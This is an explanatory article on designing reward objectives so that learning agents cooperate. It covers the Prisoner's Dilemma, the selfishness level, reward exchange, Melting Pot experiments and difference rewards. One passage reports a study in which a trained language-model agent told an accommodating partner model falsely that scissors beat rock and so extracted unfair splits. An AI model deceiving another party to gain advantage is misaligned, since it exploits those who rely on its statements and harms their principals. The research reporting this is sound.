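# Designing agent objectives that lead learning agents to cooperate without mutual trust

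## Why learning agents fail to cooperate, and what a designer can change

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Firms use such agents to bid for advertising space and to set prices, and agents built on language models increasingly deal with one another on behalf of their users. In these settings, each agent's score depends on what the other agents do. Researchers who study agent objectives try to work out what the score should reward so that agents working for different people reach outcomes that are good for all of those people, even when no one involved has reason to trust anyone else. They draw on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment.

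An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal's payoff is what the principal gains or loses from an outcome. The agent's objective is the function that training pushes the agent to maximise. The objective may differ from the payoff, but problems can arise even when they match. For instance, web crawlers that gather training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites until their combined traffic took some of the sites down. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) gives this episode as an example of a social dilemma, because each crawler did what its owner wanted and the owners were jointly worse off.

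### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Formally, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

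| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its partner cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for a player whatever the others do. If both players defect, each gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

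Social welfare, the sum of the principals' payoffs, is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Because the sum varies from cell to cell, this is a general-sum game, with joint gains to be had as well as conflict over them. (The sum counts only the principals. If they are two shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers pay for it, and an economist would call it collusion.)

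If the agent cooperates with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*, the agent's expected payoff in this game is 1 − *x* + 3*y*. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so most of what an agent can gain depends on its partner's choice.

### How learners arrive at defection

An independent learner improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In policy-gradient methods, the agent's behaviour is a set of adjustable probabilities, and after each batch of play the learning rule shifts them to raise the agent's own expected reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that reward is 1 − *x* + 3*y*, where *x* is the agent's probability of cooperating and *y* is its partner's. The slope with respect to *x* is −1 whatever the partner does, so every update lowers *x*. The 3*y* term has no influence on the update because it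 does not contain *x*. The partner's learning rule lowers *y* for the same reason, and both agents end up with a payoff of 1.

Other learning agents minimise regret, which is the gap between what an agent has earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others. An agent counts as regret-minimising if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models automated bidders this way and notes that such agents end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs above, constant defection would have earned exactly 1 more in every round in which the agent cooperated and the same in every other round, so the agent's regret equals the number of times it cooperated. If its average regret goes to zero, the frequency of cooperation must also go to zero.

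With multiplicative weights, a common algorithm of this type, that can happen fast. The agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have brought. If the factor is *e* raised to one tenth of the payoff, defection's weight gains about 10 per cent on cooperation's every round, whatever the partner does. For an agent that starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect, the chance of cooperating is below 1 per cent by round 50.

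Regret is calculated with the partner's past play held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the partner would have played differently if the agent had. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, described regret-minimising agents as lacking any "theory of mind", meaning that such an agent never sets out to punish or reward another. People who meet repeatedly can use punishment and reward to keep each other cooperating.

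Not every simple learner defects. Q-learning, one of the basic reinforcement-learning algorithms, keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of the long-run value of each action *a*. After taking an action and receiving a reward *r*, the learner updates that action's estimate:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q* − *Q*(*a*)]

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts the future. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random to explore. If the partner's behaviour were fixed, the estimate for defection would settle 1 above the estimate for cooperation, and the agent would usually defect. But the partner is learning too. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed that two such learners can fall into cycles in which they cooperate much of the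 time, although defection is dominant and neither has any memory of past rounds.

The cause is an outdated estimate of the reward for cooperating. While both agents cooperate, an occasional experiment with defection earns a high reward, so the estimate for defection rises until one agent switches to it, and the other soon follows. Mutual defection earns a low reward, and the estimate for defection drops fast because both agents are now defecting constantly. Both rarely cooperate, so the estimate for cooperation stays near the level it had when the partner was cooperating. Cooperation looks attractive again, and both agents return to it.

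Banchio and Mantegazza studied a family of games in which two players can invest in a shared pool that grows by a factor *g*. At *g* = 1.5, doubling the payoffs and subtracting 3 gives those in the table above, and this rescaling doesn't affect the learning. Their formula for the critical rate of exploration, 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*), then gives about 0.42. Agents that explore more than this always end in mutual defection. If they explore less, some starting estimates lead to a state in which they cooperate at least half the time. The result holds for a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start from the same estimates, though simulations of the original algorithm show similar cycles. This cooperation is a poor basis for a design because it comes from an error in the agents' estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that it disappears in algorithms that update the estimates for all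 actions at the same speed.

Memory offers a sounder route to cooperation, because an agent that remembers the last round can respond to it. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, found ranges of payoffs and learning parameters in which Q-learners with one round of memory spend more time in cooperative strategies than in constant defection. Learning agents therefore don't always defect, but ordinary learning rules contain nothing that favours cooperation and often lead to defection.

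Most practical settings are too complex for a four-cell payoff table and are usually modelled as Markov games, which are played over many steps. At each step, the agents act simultaneously, their joint action changes a shared state, and each agent receives its own reward. When several boats fish a lake, for example, the state is the stock of fish. Piche and colleagues trained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three such games, using a policy-gradient method that updated each agent on its own reward alone. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the name removed and the actions relabelled A and B so that the models could not simply recall the textbook answer.

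Training pushed language models into mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The social norms they had absorbed from human writing and earlier training gave some reason to hope for better, and all the models began with average rewards above the level of mutual defection. Their rewards fell to that level as each agent learned from its own rewards, although no one had asked the agents to be selfish. In one set of runs with a Qwen model, every run ended at an average reward of 1.0, the payoff of mutual defection.

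### When the objective matches, or nearly matches

Badly set objectives are one possible reason that learning agents fail to cooperate. To separate this cause from others, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a delegation game, which consists of two games that share the same set of strategies. The agents choose strategies according to their objectives, and the principals receive payoffs according to a second set of functions. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. If a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the coast road, control has failed. If both cars take the motorway because their passengers prefer it, and then get in each other's way, control has worked perfectly but cooperation has failed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes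 the same distinction between "vertical" problems, which have one principal to satisfy, and "horizontal" problems, which have several principals whose preferences all count.

Aligning each agent with its principal (the vertical problem) does not ensure that the agents cooperate with one another (the horizontal problem). Sourbut and colleagues proved that even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always responds optimally, the only equilibrium of a two-player game can forfeit almost the entire range of possible welfare. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 100, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 101 while the other player gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and together lose 198 of a possible 200.

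Bringing the agents' objectives closer to each other, or to some common good, can also fail, as Conitzer and Oesterheld showed using the Traveler's Dilemma. In this game, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. The public cares only about overall quality. Each agent's objective is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if they tie.

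If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10 (6 for the quality and 4 for the bonus) and leaves its partner with 6. The partner's best reply is 5, which scores 9, while matching at 6 would score 8. Against any quality above 0, the best reply is exactly one lower, so no pair of qualities above 0 is stable. At 0, neither agent can go lower. Both score 2 and the service is worthless, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld expected typical learners, including no-regret learners, gradient learners and Q-learners with random exploration, to converge there, though the cycles described above are a reason for some caution about Q-learners.

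A bonus of 4 on a scale of 0 to 7 is arguably not a small departure from the common good, but the scale can grow while the bonus stays the same. If the qualities ran from 0 to 100, two agents at the top would score 102 each, and the same undercutting would still take them down to 2. Sourbut and colleagues have a similar general result for a family of games. As the number of actions grows, the agents' objectives approach perfect agreement, while the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the whole range of welfare.

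The size of the bonus does affect whether undercutting is worthwhile. With whole-number qualities, an agent that undercuts by one step gives up 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so it benefits only if the bonus is greater than 2. With a bonus of 1, two agents at quality 7 would stay there. To tell whether cooperation will hold, a designer must therefore look at what an agent gains from its next available move. How similar the objectives look over the whole game can be a poor guide to that gain.

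### What the absence of trust rules out

People often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they trust each other. In a design that doesn't rely on trust, no agent's cooperation can depend on another's promise. An agent that has promised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to commit credibly to peaceful agreements among the widely recognised causes of damaging conflict, along with uncertainty about what the other side will do.

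Statements about objectives are no safer to rely on. A principal may announce that its agent maximises everyone's welfare, but a selfish principal would announce the same, and the others may be unable to check. The observability of an objective is how well one party can tell what another's agent is actually maximising. If a design needs high observability, the designer has to explain where it comes from.

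In experiments by Piche and colleagues, communication did not lead agents to cooperate. In their game, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how to divide the coins. Agents trained on their own rewards told each other their hands honestly, but then each proposed to take all the coins.

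The remaining option is goodwill, a disposition to cooperate whatever the other side does, but it offers no defence against exploitation, which means gaining at a cooperative agent's expense by defecting against it. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that tended to be accommodating in this game when run at low reasoning effort. During training, the agent's reward rose and the model's fell. Some of the agent's messages claimed that scissors beat rock, and the model accepted the unfavourable splits that followed.

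Other arrangements can still substitute for trust. A contract that a court or a platform will enforce changes the payoffs, as does a payment that goes through automatically. If one side can read the source code of the other's program, it can inspect the program instead of relying on a stated intention.

### Who is in a position to change what

A designer's options depend on what the designer controls. In the simplest case, one designer sets every agent's objective, as when a firm runs its own fleet of warehouse robots. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this designer could train both agents to maximise the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating then raises an agent's score from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

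When each principal sets only its own agent's objective, one may adopt the sum of the payoffs while the other does not. The first agent then cooperates, the second defects, and the first principal gets 0. Each principal must therefore consider how its choice will affect the other agents' behaviour. Kolumbus and Nisan showed that a principal may do better by giving its agent an objective other than the principal's true payoff.

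An outsider, such as a regulator or marketplace operator, may be able to change the payoffs even if it can't change any agent's objective. Here, a fine of 2 for each defection would be enough. Against a cooperator, defecting would then yield 2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Against a defector, it would yield −1, compared with 0 for cooperating. Agents that maximize only their own rewards would therefore learn to cooperate. The outsider must be able to detect defection and collect the fine.

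Dafoe and colleagues distinguished the perspective of one party trying to do well among others from that of a planner seeking the welfare of a whole population. The single designer and the outsider are both planners, but they have very different powers, so a proposal's prospects depend heavily on which of them would carry it out. Hammond and colleagues argued that modifying the agents' objectives, or requiring all of them to use the same learning algorithm, is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. They allowed that developers might reduce some dispositions that feed conflict, such as vengefulness, by changing the training data or process.

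The Cooperative AI Foundation applies the same judgement when funding research. In its call for proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, it wrote that it does not expect to support work in which agents share rewards, or which otherwise assumes control over how every agent is designed or trained. It wants good outcomes among agents that selfishly pursue their own goals, and assuming shared rewards removes that selfishness from the start. It advises applicants whose schemes rely on an outsider to identify the kind of institution that could fill that role. This policy is about where research is most needed, so it does not count against shared rewards for a firm that controls all its agents.

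The Cooperative AI Foundation also has criteria for methods by which agents influence one another, and they make good tests for any objective or payment scheme. If everyone adopts the method, welfare should be high, at least with high probability. Universal adoption should be an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by abandoning the method. The method should also be robust when some do not adopt it.

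Some of these are easy to pass. Unconditional cooperation gives the best total in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both agents practise it, but either principal can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by abandoning it, and one that keeps to it alone gets 0. Unconditional defection is an equilibrium and is safe against everyone, but it yields a total welfare of only 2. The Foundation did not specify how much robustness is enough. A reasonable floor is what a principal's agent would earn if everyone were selfish, which is 1 in this game.

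Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split show that a method can do well on some of the tests and badly on others. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each per round when paired with each other, close to the maximum, whereas selfishly trained agents earned 27.5 each among themselves. A selfish agent paired with one of these cooperators earned 50.6, so an agent gained almost nothing by abandoning the method. The cooperator in that pairing earned only 17.5, well below the 27.5 that selfish agents earned with each other.

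## Measuring how far individual and group interests diverge

An agent trained on the sum of everyone's rewards gives every other agent's reward the same weight as its own. In many games, a much smaller weight is enough to make cooperation an agent's best choice. The smallest such weight measures how far individual and group interests diverge, and a designer can try to find it before choosing an objective.

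### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed adding a multiple of social welfare to every player's payoff. If player *i* has payoff *p*ᵢ and SW is social welfare, the player's new objective is

*r*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + α · SW

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which a social optimum (an outcome with the highest possible social welfare) is a Nash equilibrium. If the level is 0, the game already has such an equilibrium.

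In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the social optimum is mutual cooperation, where each player's new objective is worth 3 + 6α. A player that defects alone gets 4 + 4α. Defecting stops being profitable once α reaches 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. Dividing the lone defector's gain of 1 by the resulting loss in social welfare of 2, from 6 to 4, gives the same number. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of a deviation. They proved that in a game with finitely many strategies and a single social optimum, the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation from that optimum.

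The selfishness level measures how strongly players are tempted, which can differ greatly from how much they stand to lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where two players forfeit 198 of a possible 200, a lone defector gains 1 and reduces the pair's total by 99. The selfishness level is therefore only 1/99, so a slight concern for the other player would be enough to prevent the loss of 198. Apt and Schäfer proved that the two quantities are unrelated in general. For any selfishness level above 0 and any factor, they could construct a game in which the optimum exceeds the best equilibrium by that factor.

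Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the Tragedy of the Commons, each player decides how much of a shared resource to use, and every unit is worth less as total use rises. Social welfare is highest when the players together use half the resource. If one player then takes a small extra amount ε, its payoff rises roughly in proportion to ε, while social welfare falls by only ε². The ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite α makes the optimum exactly an equilibrium.

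Getting close to the optimum is much easier than reaching it exactly. With two players, the equilibrium of this game yields 98 per cent of the highest possible welfare at α = 1, compared with 89 per cent at α = 0. An infinite selfishness level is therefore not a reason to reject a game if nearly optimal results are enough.

### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

Apt and Schäfer's formula adds reward to the game without explaining who supplies it. That doesn't matter to a designer who sets every agent's training objective, because the extra reward is only a number in a program. Separate principals who want to change one another's incentives have to find the money. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, therefore redistribute what the players already earn. Under reward exchange, each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward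 and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* ends up with

*r*′ᵢ = *s* · *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

At *s* = 1 the agents are entirely selfish. At *s* = 1/*n* everyone has an equal stake in everything, and each agent does best by maximising social welfare. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still a dominant strategy for all of them. (Strictly, it is a limit, since an agent that keeps exactly this share may be indifferent.)

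In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating agent bears a share *s* of the cost of 1 and receives a share 1 − *s* of its partner's gain of 3, so cooperating changes its final reward by

3(1 − *s*) − *s* = 3 − 4*s*

This is positive whenever *s* is below 3/4, whatever the partner does, so the self-interest level is 3/4. The same expression is the slope that a policy-gradient learner follows. If each agent keeps 70 per cent, the slope rises from −1 to +0.2, and every update makes cooperation more likely. Once both agents cooperate, the principals lose nothing under this arrangement, because each passes on 0.9 and receives 0.9.

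In this game, a selfishness level of 1/2 and a self-interest level of 3/4 describe the same balance between an agent's own payoff and its partner's. With α = 1/2, an agent's objective is 1.5 times its own payoff plus 0.5 times its partner's, a ratio of three to one. An agent that keeps 3/4 of its reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's weights the two in the same ratio.

### Equilibrium or dominance

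The two measures can disagree because Apt and Schäfer require only that a social optimum be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant. In Willis and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a player that expects its partner to defect should defect too. To make cooperation the better choice even then, the players can keep at most 2/3 of their rewards.

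*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that the measures can also disagree in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares the payoff for mutual defection with the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In the running game both are 1, and the two measures agree. If mutual defection paid 1.5 instead, the selfishness level would still be 1/2, but at that level mutual defection would remain an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. For cooperation to become dominant, agents would have to keep less than 5/8 of their rewards, instead of less than 3/4.

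When agents can't trust each other, making cooperation a dominant strategy is safer than making it only an equilibrium, because an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. If cooperation is only an equilibrium, an agent needs some reason to expect its partner to cooperate, and learners that start out defecting may never stop.

### Larger groups and unequal transfers

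Whether cooperation gets harder in a larger group depends on how the benefits of cooperating are spread. Suppose an agent gives up 1 by cooperating and produces a benefit of 3, divided equally among the other agents. With *n* agents, Willis and colleagues' formula then gives a self-interest level of 3/(*n* + 2), which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/4 for ten. The level falls because each of the other agents gains less as the group grows, and so has less to offer in return.

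Apt and Schäfer's version for *n* players leads to a different conclusion, because each cooperator provides the full benefit of 3 to every other player. The selfishness level falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/5 with three and 1/26 with ten. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, since α multiplies a sum over more players as the group grows. Under reward exchange, players in this version could keep up to 3/4 of their rewards in a group of any size.

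Equal exchange can also be wasteful, because an agent gives part of its reward to others whose behaviour doesn't affect it. Willis and colleagues therefore defined a general self-interest level, for which each agent may pass different shares to different agents. A table of transfers lists the share of its reward that each agent keeps and the share it gives to each other agent. Of the tables that make cooperation dominant, the best is the one in which the smallest share kept by any agent is largest, and that share is the general self-interest level.

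They illustrated the idea with two three-player games. In both, a player gains 1 by defecting. In the cyclical game, a cooperator gives 3 to the next player in a circle and nothing to the other. In the symmetrical game, it gives 1.5 to each. Equal exchange produces a self-interest level of 3/5 in both games. But in the cyclical game, each player can send its whole transfer to the one player whose cooperation benefits it. A cooperator then receives 1 − *s* of the 3 it creates, twice what equal exchange would return, and the general self-interest level rises to 3/4. In the symmetrical game, every player depends equally on both others, so the general level stays at 3/5.

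The gap between equal exchange and targeted transfers widens with more players. In a circle of ten, equal exchange would leave each player with at most 1/4 of its reward, while targeted transfers would leave 3/4. A designer who knows who affects whom can therefore have each agent give up much less of its reward.

Finding the best transfers is a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation, but the problem grows quickly with the number of players. In Willis and colleagues' test, a laptop took 0.02 seconds with 8 players and 86 seconds with 17, and the time roughly tripled with each added player.

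### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than a few agents, but a Schelling diagram shows the same conflict on a two-dimensional chart. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example there is only one other agent, so each curve has two points. The cooperation curve runs from 0 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 4. Defection is higher at both ends, so it is dominant. But the right end of the cooperation curve, at 3, is above the left end of the defection curve, at 1, so both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both agents keep 70 per cent of their rewards, the cooperation curve runs from 1.2 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 2.8, which makes cooperation dominant.

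Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the diagram to distinguish two motives for defecting, fear and greed. If the defection curve is above the cooperation curve on the left, where few others cooperate, agents have reason to defect for fear of being exploited. If it is above on the right, where most others cooperate, they have reason to exploit the cooperators out of greed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while the Stag Hunt has only fear, so its curves cross.

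In a Markov game, cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour rather than single actions, so researchers must produce examples of each before they can draw the curves. Hughes and colleagues did this by altering the environment. In a game about harvesting apples, for instance, they prevented some agents from picking where apples were scarce. The resulting diagram compares only the behaviours the researchers chose, and a third behaviour might bring an agent more reward than either.

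### Estimating the level by training

Roesch and colleagues made an early attempt to extend the selfishness level to Markov games. They proposed calculating it separately for each state in which the agents face a dilemma and taking the highest value. This was too complex to calculate in their experiments, so they set α by hand. At α = 100, social welfare improved noticeably in both environments, but an agent with that objective gives others almost the same weight as itself. The experiments therefore didn't show how small an α would have been enough.

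In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold by training agents at one share after another. They used three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of test games for groups of learning agents.

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples regrow faster when more remain in the same patch, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers.
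- In Clean Up, seven agents also earn 1 per apple, but apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time and earns nothing directly.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 divided among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating any mushroom makes more of that colour grow.

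Willis and colleagues began by training selfish agents, each learning separately to maximise its own reward. They trained one agent alone in the environment, then added others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and their total reward collapsed.

Willis and colleagues then introduced reward exchange and continued training the same agents, lowering in stages the share of its own reward that each agent kept. This was a demanding test because the agents had already learned to be selfish. If they abandon well-established selfish habits at a given share, learning probably leads to cooperation from other starting points too. This is evidence, but not proof, that cooperation is dominant.

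The team repeated the process with five random seeds, which set different starting points for the random parts of training. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They compared the share that had the highest average total reward with the other shares using Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group. Their estimate of the self-interest level was the largest share that did not do significantly worse than the best one. The table gives the mean total reward near the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

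| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, all five runs had recovered once agents kept only 0.29 of their rewards. At 0.33 the mean was significantly lower, so Willis and colleagues placed the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 0.29 values its own apples about two and a half times as much as any one other agent's. For Clean Up, they estimated a level between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25, an agent values its own apples about twice as much as any one other agent's. By this measure, both environments are much harder than the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, although an agent can still favour itself over each of the others.

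In recordings from Clean Up made before reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the apples the other agents picked.

The threshold in Commons Harvest is easy to see in the averages, but the one in Clean Up is less certain. Willis and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its *p*-value was below 0.1. The *p*-value for a share of 0.29 in Clean Up was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have put the threshold one step higher, at 0.29 to 0.33. They acknowledged that more seeds or longer training might change the results somewhat.

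The benchmark also depends on what the agents learned. Even at their best, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than a single trained agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way and the seventh had shared what it collected.

### A failure of learning that looked like a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange did not help, and total reward fell slightly as agents kept less of their own reward. The Schelling diagram suggests that this is because the game does not fit Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, in which every additional cooperator raises social welfare. Welfare was highest when one agent defected, and agents were also generally better off cooperating.

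Green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent because of how they regrow. An agent earns less at first from eating a green mushroom than a red one, but eating it makes more green mushrooms grow. Other agents eat those, and the first agent gets part of the benefit. Agents that started in the full group, without the gradual introduction, ate almost only red mushrooms. They failed to discover that green ones were better because the benefit arrives many steps later.

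This looks like selfishness, so a designer who saw only the low rewards might have introduced shared rewards when the agents needed better training. Measuring the conflict first can prevent that mistake. The diagrams for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, by contrast, confirmed that both are social dilemmas. In Commons Harvest, an agent did better by defecting no matter how many others cooperated.

### Why the measured level beat a full team reward

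Willis and colleagues checked their estimates with new agents that knew the environment but had never met another agent. Some kept all their rewards, some kept the measured share, and some received a full team reward, in which everyone's apples count equally. The agents that kept all their rewards did not learn to cooperate, but the other two groups did. Those that kept the measured share performed best in both environments.

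A likely explanation is that a team reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which part of the result it caused, a difficulty known as credit assignment. With seven agents, other agents may have collected six-sevenths of the apples that count towards its reward. At the measured level, an agent's own apples count for more, so its reward depends more on its own behaviour. Willis and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it separately.

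They also trained agents at a share slightly above the measured range, and these agents learned to cooperate too, but more slowly. The estimate is therefore cautious. It was chosen so that agents can escape selfish habits, and agents that have not yet formed such habits may be able to keep a larger share.

### Unequal agents and the commitment to share

The agents in these experiments all had the same abilities and started in random places. Real agents often differ in what they can do and what they stand to gain. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that research on social dilemmas in Markov games rarely deals with such asymmetry.

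Even identical agents sometimes need to act differently. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which social welfare is highest when two players cooperate and one defects. Equal exchange of rewards treats all three players alike, so it cannot determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can determine this if the players agree on the defector beforehand, but the players can then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

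When payoffs are unequal, transfers that secure cooperation may also seem unfair. Willis and colleagues almost exactly tripled one player's payoffs in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual cooperation paid that player 9 and the other 3. The transfers they calculated leave each player with 6. The first player still does better than under mutual defection, which pays it 3, but it could reasonably object to giving up a third of what it earns. The self-interest level does not show whether the final division is acceptable.

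Separate principals must also be willing to sign an agreement. In the game of Chicken, a player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign, because it can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under an agreement that makes both cooperate. Those who do sign need a common currency they value equally and a way to enforce the transfers.

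## One designer for all agents: shared rewards and difference rewards

An organisation that owns all the agents can set their rewards without anyone else's agreement. The simplest choice is a team reward, where each agent's reward is the welfare of the whole group. This makes cooperation the dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents still have to learn how to reach their common goal, and a team reward can make learning very slow.

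### Why agents learn slowly from a team reward

Suppose 101 agents play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 2 to the group's total welfare, as in the two-player game. An agent's learning rule has to detect the effect of its own cooperation on that total. If the other 100 agents each cooperate at random half the time, their choices give the total a standard deviation of 10, five times the effect of one agent's cooperation. The agent would need roughly 400 rounds, half of them spent on each action, for the difference to reach two standard errors. The other agents are also learning during those rounds, so the average drifts.

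Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares the team reward to stock options, which give every employee a reason to raise the company's value. Options usually work better in small companies, because an employee in a large one can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

A team reward can also leave some agents idle. In some systems built from language models, a "Thinker" proposes a line of reasoning, a "Solver" writes the final answer, and both earn a reward if the answer is right. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that both receive the same signal even when one of them contributes little or does harm. If the Solver can often find the answer alone, training reinforces whatever the Thinker wrote, useful or not. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes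 such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in both classical multi-agent learning and systems of language models. They resemble free riders in a social dilemma, but they are idle because their learning rule has failed to detect that they would earn more by contributing.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Wolpert and Tumer, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed rewarding each agent only for the difference it makes. Let *G* be the group's welfare, *a*ᵢ the action of agent *i*, *a*₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else, and *c*ᵢ a fixed default action. The agent's difference reward is

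*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

If the agent switches from *a*ᵢ to another action *b*ᵢ while the others stay put, the subtracted term is the same before and after. It cancels, which leaves

change in *D*ᵢ = *G*(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

The agent's reward therefore rises exactly when welfare rises, and by the same amount. This works for any default action, and for any other subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

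In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as the default, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward for cooperating | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Difference reward for defecting | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A team reward would also favour cooperation by 2, but it would change by another 2 whenever the partner changed its action. The difference reward doesn't depend on the partner's action. In the game with 101 agents, the difference reward would still be 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so an agent could learn from one try of each action what took 400 rounds before.

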